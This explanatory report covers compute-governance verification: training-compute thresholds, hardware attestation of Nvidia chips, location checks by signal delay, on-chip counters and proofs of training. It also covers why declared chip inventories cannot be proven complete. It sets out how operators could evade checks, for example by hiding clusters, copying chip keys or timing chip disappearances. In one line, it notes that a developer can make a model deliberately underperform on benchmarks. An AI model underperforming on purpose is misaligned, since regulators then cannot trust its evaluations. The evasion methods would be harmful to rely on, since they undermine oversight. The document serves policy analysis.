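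Distillation is a more direct problem for the European counting rules. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then trains a smaller one on its outputs, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all. The smaller model may learn much of what the larger one can do, but the developer does not have to count the larger model's training, so the total stays below 10^25 FLOP. Counting all of the larger model's training would also have drawbacks. If a developer distilled ten small models from one parent, each would appear to have used more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, however limited it was. Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to convert what a smaller model gains from its parent into a number of operations.

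Developers and users can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation per question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce 100 answers from which another program picks the best. Producing 100 answers takes about 100 times as much computation as producing one, but adds nothing to training compute. The same model may therefore be much more capable for a customer with a large budget than it was in a regulator's tests. Erben and colleagues would not count this computation toward a threshold for developers, because it often takes place after release and under someone else's control. They would count it when a developer uses the same techniques to train a model.

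The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that these changes make compute thresholds a poor way to manage risk. She pointed out that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones, and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues accept much of this but reply that compute is still the best measure available before a model exists. They add that a threshold only has to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, because the Commission can designate capable smaller models separately.

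The alternatives to compute also have problems. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but a developer can deliberately make a model underperform. The cost of a training run is easy to understand, but companies disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and the price of computation falls every year. Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmarks alongside compute, for instance to investigate a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Such a result could equally mean that the developer understated the figure or that it has better methods.

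The reply to Hooker is convincing for the use Erben and colleagues have in mind. A large training run is a good reason to examine a model, and errors of 30% affect only the models near the threshold. The reply is weaker as an argument for ignoring models below the threshold, because distillation and better algorithms can make some of them nearly as capable as those above it. The relationship between compute and capability is weakening fastest at the low end, so a low compute figure does not prove that a model is safe.

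The compute threshold also needs regular adjustment. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how hard it is for the AI Office to plan. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

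One option in the study is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission would need to know how much compute the largest run used, and it could not rely on outside estimates while the leading developers disclose so little.

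## What does hardware attestation prove about a chip?

Some of the evidence missing from a developer's documents could come from its chips. In a hardware attestation, a chip signs a report on its identity and firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A valid attestation is good evidence that a particular chip was running approved firmware at a particular time. It does not show where the chip was, how many operations it had performed or what it was computing. Engineers have proposed other ways to verify these things, but most are further from use.

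### One attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The chip signs messages with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since.

A check of an Nvidia data-centre chip has five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip. Every chip has a different key.
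2. Nvidia signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. The verifier sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
4. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements together with the nonce. Each measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from the data that changes completely if even one character of the data changes.
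5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

Without the nonce, an operator could save one valid reply, sell the chip and send the same reply every day. A 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so the operator cannot prepare replies in advance.

Nvidia offers attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. A program on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand and cover Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, can use the monitoring but not the attestation,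 although the H100 has the necessary key and security features.

In RFC 9334 (2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines the roles in an attestation check. The table matches these roles to Nvidia's service.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip's key | Nvidia |
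| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Checks the measurements | Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The chip's operator, or a regulator who receives the result |

A regulator who accepts the pass or fail is therefore trusting Nvidia in three roles. The regulator could take over the verifier's role by sending its own nonces and comparing the measurements itself, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. It also has to be careful about accepting reports from operators, who can download them from Fleet Intelligence and could edit them undetected unless Nvidia had signed them.

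### What a valid reply establishes

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 Blackwell chips, and all return valid replies to fresh nonces. Because each chip has its own key, an official can be fairly confident that 10,000 genuine chips exist and were switched on. If another company had declared some of the same chips, the official would find the same keys on both lists. Modified firmware would produce a different measurement and fail the comparison. But the official learns nothing about chips the operator left off the list.

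A chip's reply describes the chip only at the time of the check. If checks were daily, an operator that shipped a chip abroad would miss that chip's next check. But a missing reply is not proof of wrongdoing, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has almost 50 failures a day. An official would have to follow up on the chips that did not reply.

A valid reply is good evidence only if the chip's key is still secret. Someone who had copied the key could sign replies on an ordinary computer, whatever had happened to the chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some attestation schemes. Physical attacks matter more for regulation than for most commercial uses, because the chip's owner holds the device and may have a reason to cheat. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 were designed for customers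 sharing a cloud and do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

Attackers differ in what they can afford. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid reporting rules to try changing software, which signed firmware can largely prevent. Better-funded groups could attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. A state laboratory could take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive even for a state. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, because one change would affect every chip produced. As a standard, he recommends hardware on which inspectors could later find evidence of tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with.

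Attestation also depends on the chip's maker being honest and keeping its signing key secure. Nvidia could sign a certificate for a key that was not inside any chip, and so could a thief who had Nvidia's signing key. An American regulator may be willing to accept this risk, but a Chinese official checking compliance with a treaty would have much less reason to trust Nvidia's certificates, and an American official would have the same doubt about Huawei's.

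Finally, the reference values must be right. If Nvidia listed the wrong value, unaltered chips would fail or altered ones would pass. Even when the values are right, a match shows that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia approved, but that firmware could still have a security flaw.

### Place, amount and kind of work

Ansari rates mechanisms for checking AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a working system. The table gives his April 2026 ratings for attestation and its main extensions.

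| Claim | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Attestation of the chip and its firmware | Near-term using commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist a state with physical access |
| Place | Timing of the chip's replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Amount of work | Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Kind of work | Attestation of the training program | Requires R&D |
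| Kind of work | Recording the cluster's network traffic | Not rated |
| Kind and amount of work | Proof of training | Requires R&D |

Attestation is already on sale, but Ansari rates it as near-term because a regulator would still have to build a system around it.

### Location from signal delay

A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a nonce and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, where light travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

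An operator can delay a reply to make a chip appear further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Fast replies are therefore much more informative than slow ones. A 40-millisecond reply could come from Hong Kong or from a chip next door on a congested network. The measured delay also includes the time the chip needs to sign the reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. A verifier with servers in several places can combine the maximum distances from each to narrow down the chip's location.

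Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne estimating that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Spoofing many chips would require dedicated equipment, but the timing of a reply only shows where the key is. If someone had copied the key from a chip in China to a computer in Singapore, the reply would come from Singapore.

Nvidia has developed its own location software, later named Fleet Intelligence. When the company announced it in December 2025, it described an optional service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. The software estimates location from network delays and other data that the chips report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (November 2026). The article also reports that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies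 in the region to join the service if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November Nvidia made the software compulsory for all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the aim is to combat smuggling and diversion. Operators would use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips during US Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would inspect customers' sites after delivery.

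Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TechRadar reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. If each had the computing power of three H100s, 100,000 chips would make up at most 2% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026.

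The monitoring program runs on a server that the operator controls, so the operator could alter the location estimate if it depends on unsigned data from that server. A timed reply signed inside the chip would be much stronger evidence, but Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the H100.

A correct location also does not show who is using the chip, since the user may be renting it over the internet from another country. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

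### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

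The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", but it does not require every chip to report its location. The department could choose from several options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. The company attestations are ordinary written assurances, not statements signed by hardware. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version also allows existing commercial security practices to count and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

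The department could therefore satisfy the law with measures much weaker than signed, timed replies. The committee's text permits, for example, a "periodic" audit at the customer's site. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in advance, and argues for random or short-notice visits. The objection is sound, although the word "periodic" would not prevent the department from choosing random dates.

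The dispute over whether the bill's tracking requirements are feasible has narrowed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But Nvidia's decision to make its own location software compulsory later in November supports Foster's account, at least for a software-based method.

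The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not give an American regulator the location of chips in domestic data centres, where companies do much of the largest-scale training.

### Counting operations on the chip

With a trustworthy counter inside each chip, a compute estimate could use measured utilisation instead of an assumed figure. The chip could sign the count with the same kind of key it uses for attestation.

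H100s already have counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power. But engineers designed these counters to help find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator determined to cheat. He suggests adapting them for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and developing stronger designs for treaties.

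One stronger design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and it disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits with 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small circuits would have enough room for protection against physical attacks.

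Another design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), places a separate processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors all the chip's instructions and data transfers and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. The processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Its designers have not published how much it would slow the chip down.

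Nobody has demonstrated a working prototype of a secure on-chip meter. One study that Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. By that estimate, widespread coverage would take at least five and a half years from the start of work.

An accurate count would also differ from the figure the law requires. The European rules exclude calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, which can add a third to the count. A developer whose chips counted 1.3 × 10^25 operations might have used slightly less than 10^25 under those rules. The counter also counts all the work on a chip, including failed experiments and answers to customers. It gives the regulator a reliable upper limit for those chips, but the developer still has to explain how it divided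 the total among different uses.

### Recording a cluster's network traffic

Evidence about the kind of work a chip does can come from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. A gateway device would hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the full data.

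Later, the verifier could choose a period and demand the data recorded in it. The operator could not substitute a more innocent-looking version, because its hash would not match. The data would go to a separate computing facility that keeps it confidential. The facility would rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs and check that it produced the recorded outputs. An operator that claimed to be only answering customers' questions with one model would have difficulty explaining traffic that contained another model's weights.

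The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of data packets or in header fields that software can set freely, so the gateway would change the timing and replace the contents of those fields with random values. If either side chose these values, it could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. An optical splitter also gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building.

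This arrangement does not require a processor that both sides trust. That would be valuable in a treaty, since no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues. The system still depends on physical monitoring of the building, because a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the gateway.

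Cankaya and colleagues focus on clusters that run finished models for customers. Their gateway would not directly stop a secret training run inside such a cluster, but it would make it difficult to get the resulting model out. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If an operator could smuggle out only a kilobyte per second, exporting the model would take about 32 years, but exporting a short text, such as the answer to a research question, could take seconds. More taps on the connections between chips could reveal the hidden work itself, an option Cankaya and colleagues are studying.

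The proposal is a design rather than a working system. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively inexpensive parts. The method is meant to work for clusters of about 100,000 chips, where the operator would have to store all the hashed traffic for as long as an agreement required.

### Attested programs and proofs of training

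A chip can in principle attest to a training program in the same way that it attests to its firmware. It would run the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read or change, and sign a measurement of the program. A regulator might then confirm, without seeing the model, that a developer had run a particular safety test or had not used a prohibited data set.

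This is harder for a training run than for a single chip, because thousands of chips have to work together inside the protection. Ansari reports that Nvidia's protection did not yet work across several chips. However, he relies on earlier studies, which also mention Nvidia's plans to add this support in its next generation, so newer hardware may be less limited. Ansari also treats SGX, Intel's version of the technology, as a warning, because researchers repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities in it.

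Proofs of training rely on repeating part of the work. In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. The verifier selects some intervals, trains on the recorded data from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the weights saved at the end. A close match supports the developer's account of the kind and amount of work behind the model.

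Random selection keeps the cost down. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them. If the verifier repeats 60 intervals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

Repeating 6% of a 10^26 FLOP run would still require 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about what 1,950 H100s could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If only one interval were false, this check would have a 6% chance of finding it.

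The repeated calculation may not match the original exactly. Chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The verifier has to allow for small differences, but a large allowance gives a dishonest developer room to alter the record.

Proof of learning starts from the model the developer chose to show, so it cannot by itself reveal a second model trained on the same chips. To address this, Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware periodically save a hash of the weights the chip is working on. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips and require the developer to match each hash to a declared training run. A hash that matched none would be evidence of undeclared work.

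A zero-knowledge proof would be the ideal way to protect the developer's secrets, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and proposes that both sides use a neutral cluster for the checks instead. Both sides would have to trust that cluster with the model's weights and training data, and researchers have not yet developed a protocol for it that is both provably secure and efficient.

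## Why can attestation not prove that a declared inventory is complete?

A chip signs a reply only when it receives a request, and a verifier can send requests only to the chips it knows about. If an operator leaves 35,000 chips off its list, every declared chip can pass the attestation check while the verifier learns nothing about the others. Researchers have proposed three ways around this: a list of every key that chip makers have issued, chips that stop working without a licence, and a rule that keeps all chips in monitored sites. Each makes hiding chips harder but relies on facts that someone has to establish by other means.

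### Two worlds with the same replies

The verifier sends a fresh random number to every chip that the operator declares and collects the signed replies. Each reply depends on the chip's key, its firmware and the random number. If the verifier times the replies, the evidence also includes network delays, which vary by chance. None of this evidence depends on any chips the operator has hidden.

Suppose the operator declares 100,000 H100s. In one world, these are all the chips it has, so H is empty. In the other, it has 35,000 more in a building that the verifier has never heard of. At 40% utilisation, the hidden chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 84 days. Yet the probability of receiving any particular set of replies is the same in both worlds:

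P(R | H is empty) = P(R | H holds 35,000 chips)

Any test of completeness is a rule that takes R and returns either "complete" or "incomplete". Since R has the same probabilities in both worlds, the rule will return "incomplete" equally often in both. If it flags the dishonest operator half the time, it also flags the honest one half the time. An official who put the chance of a hidden cluster at 10% before the check should still put it at 10% after 100,000 valid replies.

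Attestation can check the chips on a declared inventory, but it cannot reveal chips that were never declared, just as a teacher who calls the register will not discover a child whose name is not on it. Passing every check is little reason to trust that an operator has declared all its chips, because an operator that plans to hide some has good reason to make the rest of its declaration perfect.

Stronger cryptography makes replies from declared chips harder to forge, but it can't reveal undeclared ones. Inspecting a random sample of the declared chips has the same limit. If 1% of them did not exist, inspectors who looked for 300 at random would have a 95% chance of noticing, but they would not find a hidden chip even if they inspected all 100,000 declared chips. A sample from the maker's sales records is more useful, because it can include chips that the operator left out. Shavit's *What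 does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes inspecting a sample of each owner's chips, but also requires governments to monitor the supply chain, because an owner could otherwise buy chips secretly and understate its total.

The argument assumes that hidden chips leave no trace on declared ones, which holds for checks on identity, firmware and location but not always for checks on the chips' past workloads. If the operator trained a model on H and then ran it for customers on D, a verifier looking for the model's origin would find no training record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a violator develops prohibited methods on a secret cluster and then uses them in a large training run on monitored chips, because those chips are a major source of compute. Inspectors who reviewed the code for that run might recognise the methods,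 but they would have nothing to review if both the research and the training stayed in secret data centres.

### Which goal each kind of evidence serves

Baker and colleagues split their checks on declared and undeclared uses of compute into four goals. The table matches these goals to the main kinds of technical evidence.

| Goal | Question for the verifier | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Did the declared work happen as described? | Signed workload certificates, repeating part of the work, recorded network traffic |
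| 1.B | Did the declared models, data and code follow the rules? | Tests in protected hardware or on separate trusted chips |
| 2.A | Does the declared work account for all use of the known clusters? | Signed workload certificates, recorded network traffic, power meters and other sensors |
| 2.B | Are there hidden clusters? | Tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, chips or servers that work only while they comply |

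A workload certificate is a chip's signed record of the model, data and code behind a result. Sensors can reveal undeclared work in a known cluster if, for example, the chips use more power than the declared work needs. The identity and firmware attestation that Nvidia sells does not by itself achieve any of the four goals. It is most useful for 2.A, because it helps establish how many chips the operator has to account for.

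The two-worlds argument applies to goal 2.B. The hidden cluster could be in a locked room of a data centre that inspectors already visit, and signed replies from the chips in the next room would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear sites for hidden rooms and pipes, including during construction.

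Even an elaborate technical system may not address goal 2.B. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network gateway for goals 1.A and 2.A, and state that undeclared hardware is outside its scope. That scope is reasonable for one device, but a treaty that relied on the gateway would need a separate way to find hidden clusters.

Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will usually choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would detect a false training record or an undeclared run in a known cluster 95% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time. The system then has roughly a 20% chance of catching a careful violator, and raising the 95% to 99.9% with better attestation would not change that. The rule is approximate because a violator could also combine a small undeclared run in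 a known cluster with another in a hidden cluster. To guard against this, they suggest setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found a similar imbalance in eight proposals for international agreements, which focused more on controlling chips already under supervision than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They conclude that successful verification depends on finding hidden chips, because otherwise officials monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show them.

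An incomplete inventory is good enough for some purposes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal of verifying that "not many" advanced AI chips are in use at undeclared locations. A few dozen missing chips would matter little for a limit on very large training runs, but they could matter more for a rule on how people use finished models, because running a model takes far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that one such check would give high confidence only if officials monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

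### A list of every key

A verifier could ask the chip maker for a list of every key it has ever put into a chip, regardless of who bought the chip, instead of relying on the operator's list. The verifier would then require every owner to have its chips reply, and compare the keys of the chips that reply with the maker's list.

If K is accurate, every hidden chip from that maker must hold one of the keys that did not respond. If the maker has issued 4 million keys and 3.9 million respond, at most 100,000 of its chips can be hidden, whereas the operators' declarations alone set no upper limit. The verifier also knows which keys to investigate, and sales records may show who first bought the chips that hold them.

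But a key that does not respond may belong to a chip that is broken, switched off, scrapped or hidden, so the same ambiguity remains on a smaller scale. All 100,000 unresponsive chips could be broken, or 65,000 could be broken and 35,000 running in a secret data centre. The replies would be the same in either case.

Failure statistics would help only if they were very precise. If officials expected, to use invented figures, between 2% and 3% of chips to be silent for ordinary reasons, they would expect between 80,000 and 120,000 silent keys. That range spans 40,000 chips, so 35,000 hidden chips could go unnoticed.

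The timing of when chips go silent can be more revealing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that if a large number of chips stopped reporting their locations, the authorities would suspect an attempt at evasion. This would expose an operator that moved a whole cluster in a week. But an operator with several sites could let 48 chips a day go silent and have about 35,000 silent chips after two years. Chips that had never reported would show no sudden change at all.

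Officials can also make it harder for an owner to explain away a chip whose key produces no attestations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a broken or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. An owner that claimed to have thrown away 1,000 chips would need a certificate for each one. If the rule worked, officials would eventually find the chip behind each such key, have a certificate of its destruction or open an investigation.

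Even then, there may be no reliable record of chips scrapped before the rule existed. A broken chip is also harder to identify than a working one, because it may no longer be able to sign anything. Inspectors might have to rely on a printed serial number, which a counterfeiter could copy onto another dead chip.

The maker's list of keys is also a declaration, so it cannot prove that it is complete. A maker could leave keys off the list or produce chips with no key, and the two-worlds argument would then apply to the maker instead of the operator. The problem is smaller for makers because there are few of them, and they depend on outside factories and suppliers whose records an official can compare with the list.

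### Chips that need a licence

A licensing system would give owners a reason to declare hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation that their owner is complying with the rules. If each licence worked for only one key, the owner of a hidden chip would have to either request a licence, which would reveal the chip, or lose the use of it.

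This answers the two-worlds argument for the chips that have the lock, because the verifier no longer needs to find a hidden chip to limit what it can do. The limit depends on how long a licence lasts. If an operator hid 35,000 H100-speed chips immediately after renewing their licences, it could use them until the licences ran out. At 40% utilisation, they could perform:

- 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP with seven-day licences;
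- 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with 30-day licences;
- 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with 90-day licences.

Seven-day licences would keep this cluster below the European threshold of 10^25, while 90-day licences would let it pass the American threshold of 10^26. Short licences would be less convenient for honest operators, since a fault in the licensing system could soon halt their data centres.

The lock also has to withstand attack better than ordinary attestation does. Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering. This suits declared chips but is of little use for a chip in a secret data centre, because no inspector will ever examine it. The lock on a hidden chip must prevent tampering, so Baker and colleagues call for tamper-proof chips or servers, while acknowledging that the technology faces major challenges.

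Licensing also gives the issuer power over other people's chips, and the United States and China would each be reluctant to let the other shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which a country licenses its own chips through a small, known group of approving chips. The other side would monitor all communication with that group, so it would see each licence request but could not refuse it. An undeclared cluster would still need licences to keep working, and its requests would expose it.

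The most serious gap is that an unlocked chip needs no licence. Baker and colleagues therefore expect licensing to work only after officials have found the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters too. Officials would probably need satellite images and less technical methods, such as intelligence work, to find them. Licensing reduces the need to search for hidden chips later, but officials would still have to do this first search.

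Retrofitting could reduce the number of unlocked chips. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years, and think engineers could then add secure monitoring to existing chips in one to two years. But this estimate applies only if officials are already tracking the chips, and an owner hiding 35,000 chips would not submit them for retrofitting.

### Keeping every chip in a monitored site

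The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would place nearly all AI chips under physical supervision. It would apply to any cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them.

The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners, as long as inspectors had access. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over the internet.

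Consolidation simplifies inspection because a cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared facility breaks the treaty whatever it is computing, so an inspector does not have to prove that anyone trained a model on it. The low limit also restricts what people can do with the chips that stay outside. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the treaty would ban training.

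Scher and colleagues chose this approach because they consider the security features of existing chips too limited for remote monitoring, and they see no other feasible way to supervise those chips short of destroying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately, while remote location checks would need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one.

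A country can consolidate only the chips that it has found. If 35,000 are in a secret building on the first day, they will still be there on day 120 unless someone discovers them. A government can use its police and access to sales records to search for chips that a company is hiding, but it will not use them to expose a cluster that it is hiding itself. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may not give enough assurance in that case, and would add intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one country asks to inspect a suspicious site in another.

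Consolidation can still stop the problem from growing. The number of hidden chips changes from one year to the next as follows:

hidden next year = hidden this year + declared chips that slip away + new chips that escape tracking − hidden chips that fail or that officials find

Cameras, inspections and regular attestation can keep the number of declared chips that go missing close to zero. Monitoring factories can do the same for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if officials track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart follow the same order, first locating the chips and then keeping them under supervision. Attestation can therefore help keep an inventory complete, but showing that it was complete at the start requires other evidence.

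### Older chips and other makers

Older chips are the main reason why the first inventory is so difficult. In 2023, when far fewer AI chips existed, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that engineers cannot add today's remote location checks to many existing chips either, because the chips lack the firmware for them. This problem will last as long as those chips remain useful.

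A key list can include an older chip only if the maker gave it a key. The maker would have to list other chips by serial number, and a chip without a key cannot prove which number is its own. Licensing has no effect on an old chip unless its owner agrees to an upgrade. Consolidation works equally well for old and new chips, because an inspector can count both.

Chips from other makers create a similar problem. Even a complete list of Nvidia's keys could leave out up to a third of the AI computing capacity in use. Google designs its own TPUs and trains models on them, so it would be supplying the key list for its own inspection. An American verifier would need China's cooperation to check a list from Huawei.

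Leaving out one chipmaker would weaken licensing even more. Anyone planning a secret cluster would try to buy from the one company that didn't build locks into its chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt chip production at any factory that officials cannot monitor. This would work if every country with such a factory complied, but officials would first have to know about all the factories.

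Shavit expects newer chips to gradually make the old ones less important, but warns that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that his system could reliably detect. That minimum can be high. If officials cannot rule out 35,000 hidden H100s, they also cannot rule out a secret year-long run of 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

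## How closely can declared chips be checked against the number made and sold?

An owner can leave a chip out of a declaration, but a factory still made it, and the company that designed it probably has a record of the first sale. A regulator can therefore calculate how many chips are undeclared by subtracting the declared chips from the total made. Public figures for that total are probably uncertain by at least a million chips, enough to complete dozens of frontier training runs. Manufacturers' records would give a more accurate count. With a list of every chip made, inspectors could also check a random sample for missing chips.

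### The chip balance

For the world as a whole, the calculation is

chips unaccounted for = made − retired − declared

Retired chips are those that have failed or that their owners have scrapped. For a single country, one adds imports and subtracts exports:

chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − retired − declared

As an illustration, say that manufacturers have made 20 million chips, 1 million have been retired, and owners declare 19 million. The balance is zero, which looks like good news. But the first two numbers are estimates. If the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) is 1 million for production and 0.3 million for retirements, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is

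√(1.0² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04 million.

At 40% utilisation, 1.04 million H100s could carry out about 32 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. If the errors are normally distributed, officials would have to allow for about 1.7 million hidden chips to be 95% sure of covering the true number.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the production figure. Perfect knowledge of retirements would reduce the standard error only from 1.04 million chips to 1 million, whereas halving the production error would reduce it to about 580,000. To reduce it to 32,500 chips, the number needed for one run, officials would have to know the balance to within about 0.16% of production.

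False entries can also hide a gap. If a company secretly sells 500,000 chips and keeps declaring them, the balance doesn't change. The same happens if two companies declare the same chips while a third hides an equal number. Attestation can help catch both kinds of false entry.

### Who owns the chips

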